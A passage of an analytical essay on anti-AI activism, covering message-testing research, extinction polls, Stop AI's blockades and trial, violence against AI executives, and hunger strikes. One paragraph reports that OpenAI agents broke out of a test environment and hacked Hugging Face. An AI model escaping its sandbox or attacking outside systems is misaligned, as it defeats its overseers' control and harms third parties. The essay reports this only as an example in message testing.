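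This is good news for a coalition like Elmore's, because it suggests that her warnings of extinction do not make the public care less about her allies' causes. The experiments measured concern, so they provide little evidence about whether such warnings bring people out to protest. A smaller pilot by Noah C. Wilson has the same limit. In it, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. The true effect may be smaller, because participants rated their own change in concern just after reading something written to concern them.

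The most useful evidence for campaigners who want to talk about extinction comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in the summer of 2026. In these dial tests, conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) recommends a sequence that worked with all four groups. It starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to an emerging problem, future catastrophe and finally specific regulations.

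In the July round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe with quotes from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the quotes with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to people who would earlier have dismissed it as scaremongering.

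If this is right, PauseAI should spend less time quoting experts' probabilities of extinction and more time describing what AI systems have already done. It also fits the self-reference explanation, because the hacking gave people something real to connect with a danger they had known only from films. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious does not report trying a script that opened with extinction, so its tests don't show that current problems have to come first. An extinction warning that began with the Hugging Face hacking might have worked just as well.

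### Polls on extinction and loss of control

The founder's essay says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, citing a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite Seismic's report on that survey as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60 per cent.

Seismic interviewed these people in June 2025, and a single round of interviews cannot measure a fall over two years. The 67 per cent probably comes from an earlier survey, which may have used a different question or covered different countries. Seismic's staff are likely to understand their data better than an outside reader, so campaigners shouldn't repeat the claim that concern has halved. The claim that concern held steady is only a little safer. It combines several polls, and the same paper mentions others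 in which concern about AI's harms declined.

People's answers about extinction depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Among those who disagreed, about 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many others thought other threats were more urgent. Rethink Priorities (2024) instead asked British adults to name, without prompts, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Only 9 per cent named AI, while 58 per cent named climate change and 42 per cent named nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

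The two surveys covered different countries, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who would agree with PauseAI's warning rarely think of it themselves. Both predate the hacking incidents of 2026, so the share who name AI unprompted may be higher now. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults from June 2026, found overwhelming support for more active regulation of AI. But people can support regulation without fearing extinction. Those in Engagious's first round supported all six of the regulations it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

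### Marchers and signatures

The founder sees the trial's result "written in behaviour" in the turnout of 300 at PauseAI's February march and the 1,800 signatures on the Pennsylvania petition. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message, because marching also takes more effort than signing a petition, and the march had a more distant goal. If one in ten signatories would also have marched, the town would have had 180 marchers.

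The march was also a poor measure of extinction's appeal, because Pull the Plug helped organise it and many people came about present harms. Pull the Plug's own count for the whole day, including the assembly, was 500. A march about extinction alone might have drawn fewer than 300, which would help the founder's case. But a better test of which harm moves people would ask similar people to do the same thing after reading about different harms. The Lab's petition came much closer to this than a comparison between London and a small town in Pennsylvania.

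### Activists and support for a pause

Most of this research tests which message works best on the average person, but a protest group also needs a few people who will volunteer regularly for years. Suppose an extinction warning persuades one person in 500 to organise a local chapter, and a message about water persuades fifty in 500 to sign a petition. The water message would score higher in any of these tests, but PauseAI might gain more from the extinction warning. In the invented ranking above, the twenty people who chose extinction as best could include all the future organisers. The Lab's plan came closest to measuring this, because it listed joining a campaigning group among the actions the researchers might record. But joining can mean little more than leaving an email address, and the researchers would have to follow people for months to learn who stayed.

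The tests also didn't measure support for a pause. The Lab's petition called for regulation, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked about taking action in general. Engagious tested policies such as government safety testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, which would let companies go on building more powerful models. Someone angry about a data centre's water use could support all of these and still oppose a pause. A pause is a more obvious remedy for extinction than for other harms, so extinction warnings could come last in a test of general willingness to act and still win the most support for the pause PauseAI demands.

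The closest thing to evidence on this point is a remark in Engagious's findings. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States regulated its own companies, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. PauseAI also wants such an agreement, but the men were discussing safety rules and were not asked about stopping frontier AI development.

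## Stop AI's blockades and whether confrontation costs support

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and shared its fear of superintelligence, but they thought the danger called for nonviolent civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore told Goldman. Their new group, Stop AI, began blocking OpenAI's doors in October 2024.

### The case for blocking doors

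Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher who became one of Stop AI's lead organisers, explained the reasoning at a press conference before a court hearing in November 2025, according to KQED. She said she and her co-defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what others would do if they believed the same. On this view, chaining a door is a tiny wrong compared with billions of deaths, and ordinary politics would take too long.

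In an October 2024 press release, Stop AI said its members would sit in front of OpenAI's gate, accept arrest and return each time they were freed, until a judge kept them in jail. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that they had broken the law to prevent a greater, imminent harm. If they won, they hoped to go on blocking AI companies legally, and if they lost, a jury would still have heard about the danger. Stop AI predicted that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI this way. One of its organisers hoped, more modestly, that blockades would be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and encourage many other communities to act.

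However large the danger is, blockades are justified only if they reduce it. Even a small chance of preventing extinction could justify a lot of trespassing, but a blockade that turned people against a pause would make extinction more likely. The same reasoning could also be used to justify violence, so someone who accepts it for trespass needs a further reason to rule violence out. Stop AI offers a practical reason, that nonviolent movements succeed when enough people join them, and a moral one. At its last public event of 2025, a vigil outside City Hall, a speaker called the lives of AI company employees "sacred and important too".

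### The 99 per cent claim

The same press release put the probability that human-level AI would cause extinction above 99 per cent, on the grounds that nobody can prove such a system would stay safe. That doesn't follow, because a lack of proof that a system is safe doesn't show that it will kill everyone. The organiser admitted that the release had made a leap, and gave a longer argument. The organiser argued that machines able to maintain themselves would no longer need human workers. They would keep changing, and no control system could track and correct all their effects on the world. The versions best at surviving and reproducing would spread, and the conditions that suit hardware can be deadly to people. Given enough time, the organiser concluded, some uncorrected failure would kill everyone.

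This depends on the risk staying high. If the chance of a fatal failure were 1 per cent every year, the chance of surviving *n* years would be 0.99ⁿ, and the total risk would pass 99 per cent after about 459 years. If that 1 per cent instead halved each year, the total would never reach 2 per cent. Critics expected the risk to fall, because a capable system would look for its own faults and several systems could restrain one that went wrong. One critic pointed out that people at chip factories notice and fix failures long before everyone dies. The organiser replied that factories have to stay safe enough for the people who run them, and that this constraint would disappear once machines ran everything. The reply gives a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the risk would stay high for centuries.

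The argument is also about the long run, but a necessity plea requires imminent harm. The organiser doubted that human-level AI was a year away, and wanted the plea to rest partly on damage OpenAI was already doing.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Stop AI that he respected the protest but strongly wished it would drop the 99 per cent figure. He wrote that even its natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say that they "disagree with their claims about extinction being certain". Miller himself fears extinction but does not expect it. The organiser conceded that the release was badly written and corrected its survey figures, but stood by the 99 per cent. Another reader answered a similar complaint by pointing out that Extinction Rebellion had grown despite making claims that went beyond the scientific evidence. Such claims may not put off the general public, but Miller was worried about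 people who already knew the arguments.

Stop AI has since moved towards Miller's position. A PauseAI member could easily agree with Kaufmyn that there is a "credible risk". Morgan (2026), who profiled the group for the magazine UnHerd, reports that it now also talks more about surveillance, job loss and autonomous weapons. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group wanted to be honest about the stakes without its message being "all doom".

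### The trial

On Saturday 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. The offices were closed that day. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS* (2026), police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, police cited them and cut the chain.

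Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn admitted blocking OpenAI's business and wanted a trial to publicise their cause. In November 2025 a member of the defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was talking to the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The stunt made national news, but a court quashed the subpoena in December.

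Only Kaufmyn went on trial in 2026. About 20 Stop AI members came to a press conference on the day the trial opened. The only news outlet there was Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, which in California requires an emergency, a reasonable belief that breaking the law was necessary to prevent harm, and no adequate legal alternative. These requirements were awkward for the defense because Kaufmyn had blocked an empty office and turned down a legal place to protest a few feet away.

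In June the jury found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. It is unclear whether the judge let jurors consider the necessity defence. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that the judge allowed the defence and the jury rejected it. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, testified as an expert witness, which suggests that jurors heard something about the danger. But he could have testified for a reason other than necessity, such as to show that Kaufmyn's fears were sincere. Neither the District Attorney's statement nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence mentions a ruling on the defence.

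Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, which credits reduced to seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She also had to pay fines, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said the judge had dismissed the business interference charge over free speech concerns. Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August 2026 and is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).

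Kirchner missed a court hearing in November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Police jailed Reichstadter that December for allegedly returning to OpenAI despite a court order. He was still awaiting trial in February 2026. He was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened, and he spoke at her press conference.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Markus Holdo, who has written a book defending disruptive protest, disagrees. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, Holdo (2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's complaint that a 69-year-old went to jail for peaceful protest while AI executives, who admit that their products might cause extinction, did not. Kaufmyn almost certainly reached more people from jail than at her press conferences outside City Hall. It is more doubtful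 that jurors were the right audience, because they had to decide whether she had broken the law, and a conviction makes it easy for critics to claim that ordinary people heard the warning and rejected it.

### The violence of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less exclusively about extinction because very frightened people "just kind of shut down". Morgan reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, walked out of a planning meeting that November. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him.

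A member of Stop AI warned the police about Kirchner, and on 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to the offices and "murder people", although members told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat. Stop AI said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon, while PauseAI condemned his actions and said it had no connection with him. Kirchner disappeared, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened. She asked him at the press conference to get in touch.

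On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, about an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash the glass doors with a chair. He had a manifesto warning of human extinction, according to Fortune (2026). No court had tested the allegations against him when these reports appeared. Police arrested two more people that weekend after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, but it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

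PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had written 34 messages on its Discord server over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it told him yes and he then stopped posting, several months before the attack. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

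### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to recognise how little time is left. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but thinks she is raising the stakes.

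Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it is too easy to lump together people who want to destroy technology violently and those who want governments to regulate or pause it. He warns that ignoring people's concerns can cause resentment and, at the margins, violence. Elmore said that PauseAI US had "no reason to think that this person had much to do with us", because Moreno-Gama had posted on the global organisation's public server. She expects the public to get better at telling peaceful activists from violent individuals.

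Lubrano's distinction is correct, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt, who is talking about how peaceful warnings affect a few vulnerable listeners. Some people close to Stop AI share her concern. Kaufmyn worries that anxiety about catastrophe led to Kirchner's disappearance, and friends told Morgan that Kirchner had become consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, responded by asking activists to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027.

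None of this shows what caused either man's alleged actions. Someone who is already frightened or drawn to violence may look for a forum about extinction, so a man's posts there can't show that the forum changed him. Both men could also have heard the warning elsewhere, including from the heads of AI companies. It is hard to judge from two cases how often such warnings lead to violence, because many thousands of people have heard them and harmed nobody. Researchers would need to know whether violence is more common among people who hear the warnings than among similar people who don't, and violence is so rare that they might not be able to tell even from a large study.

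Campaigners can still reduce the danger without settling the question. They can avoid giving dates for the end of the world, look after distressed members and report threats, as Stop AI did with Kirchner. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that nonviolent organising also helps by giving people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, although it evidently wasn't enough for Kirchner.

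### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that a popular movement against AI would discredit the moderate safety groups that work quietly with governments. This would be a negative radical flank effect, in which a movement's most confrontational group reduces support for its moderates. The effect can also be positive, because a lawful march may look reasonable next to people chaining doors shut. Leicht's argument applies to PauseAI as well as Stop AI, since PauseAI may also look radical to an official used to policy papers.

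PauseAI answers that its protests are lawful and mainstream. Its code of conduct bans violence and requires members to obey the law, and Fournes calls the movement "extremely peaceful". But PauseAI can still be associated with other people's conduct. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked, and she faced questions about the suspect when she landed. Still, ControlAI was winning over British parliamentarians while PauseAI was protesting in London, so the protests can't have done much harm to ControlAI's lobbying there.

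The best figures come from British climate protests. Social Change Lab, which later tested messages about AI, surveyed about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. When the Lab ran surveys around Just Stop Oil's protests in April 2022, it found no fall in support for climate policies, and the share of people who said they were likely to take part in climate activism rose from about 9 to 11 per cent.

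These changes are small, and the protests may not have caused them. A United Nations climate summit was also in the news during the M25 protests, for example. The result also may not carry over to AI. Friends of the Earth had been famous for decades, and few people would have confused it with Just Stop Oil, but PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. Most British people already had opinions about climate change, whereas a blockade or an attack may be the first thing someone hears about campaigners against AI. The surveys also measured reactions to traffic disruption, so they can't be used to predict the effect of an attempted firebombing.

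Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* shows how confrontation might have a positive effect. It opened with Kaufmyn speaking from jail and mentioning extinction along with surveillance, job losses and suicides. Most of the segment then went to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who called for governments to outlaw superintelligence and asked viewers to contact their lawmakers. The programme might have invited Leahy anyway, but Kaufmyn's jail sentence gave it a reason to cover the subject that day.

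A defender of Stop AI borrowed a different case for disruption from Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Hallam cares less about the average person's opinion than about the few who admire the protest enough to join. In this view, disruption is also hard for the authorities to handle, because the protests can keep growing if the authorities ignore them and may win sympathy if they overreact. Disruption had drawn few recruits in San Francisco by the time Kaufmyn was sentenced. Gazetteer SF counted about 20 people at the press conference when her trial opened and about 20 when Stop AI announced her punishment. Her time in jail may have attracted more people afterwards.

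### Hunger strikes

Kaufmyn said after her conviction that Stop AI was shifting its focus from AI companies to San Francisco's legislators, whom she hoped to win over. But confrontation at the companies continued. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading.

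Four days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that Callender also wants the company to stop training AI and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Anthropic is very unlikely to agree to that, but TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he would end the strike if the company met any one of his eight demands. One of them, for a warning that AI might kill everyone, would be far easier for the company to meet. Callender has said he might continue for more than 40 days and target OpenAI next, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's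 San Francisco HQ*.

Callender has no confirmed connection with Stop AI, PauseAI or PauseAI US, so his strike should not be attributed to them. That mistake is easy to make because Reichstadter held a similar strike outside Anthropic in September 2025. News reports often link that strike to Stop AI, although Morgan says Reichstadter had left the group the month before. Reichstadter wanted a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and inspired another strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Both strikes got press coverage, but neither company responded. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

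By 2 December Callender had gone ten days without food. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Some want to close it. At the opening of Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, said AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take nonviolent direct action immediately. Elmore prefers "democratic change through democratic means". Her caution is consistent with taking extinction just as seriously, since someone who expects a catastrophe has every reason to avoid tactics that might make a treaty harder to win. A hunger strike is a harder case for PauseAI than a blockade, because it can be lawful and still kill the striker.
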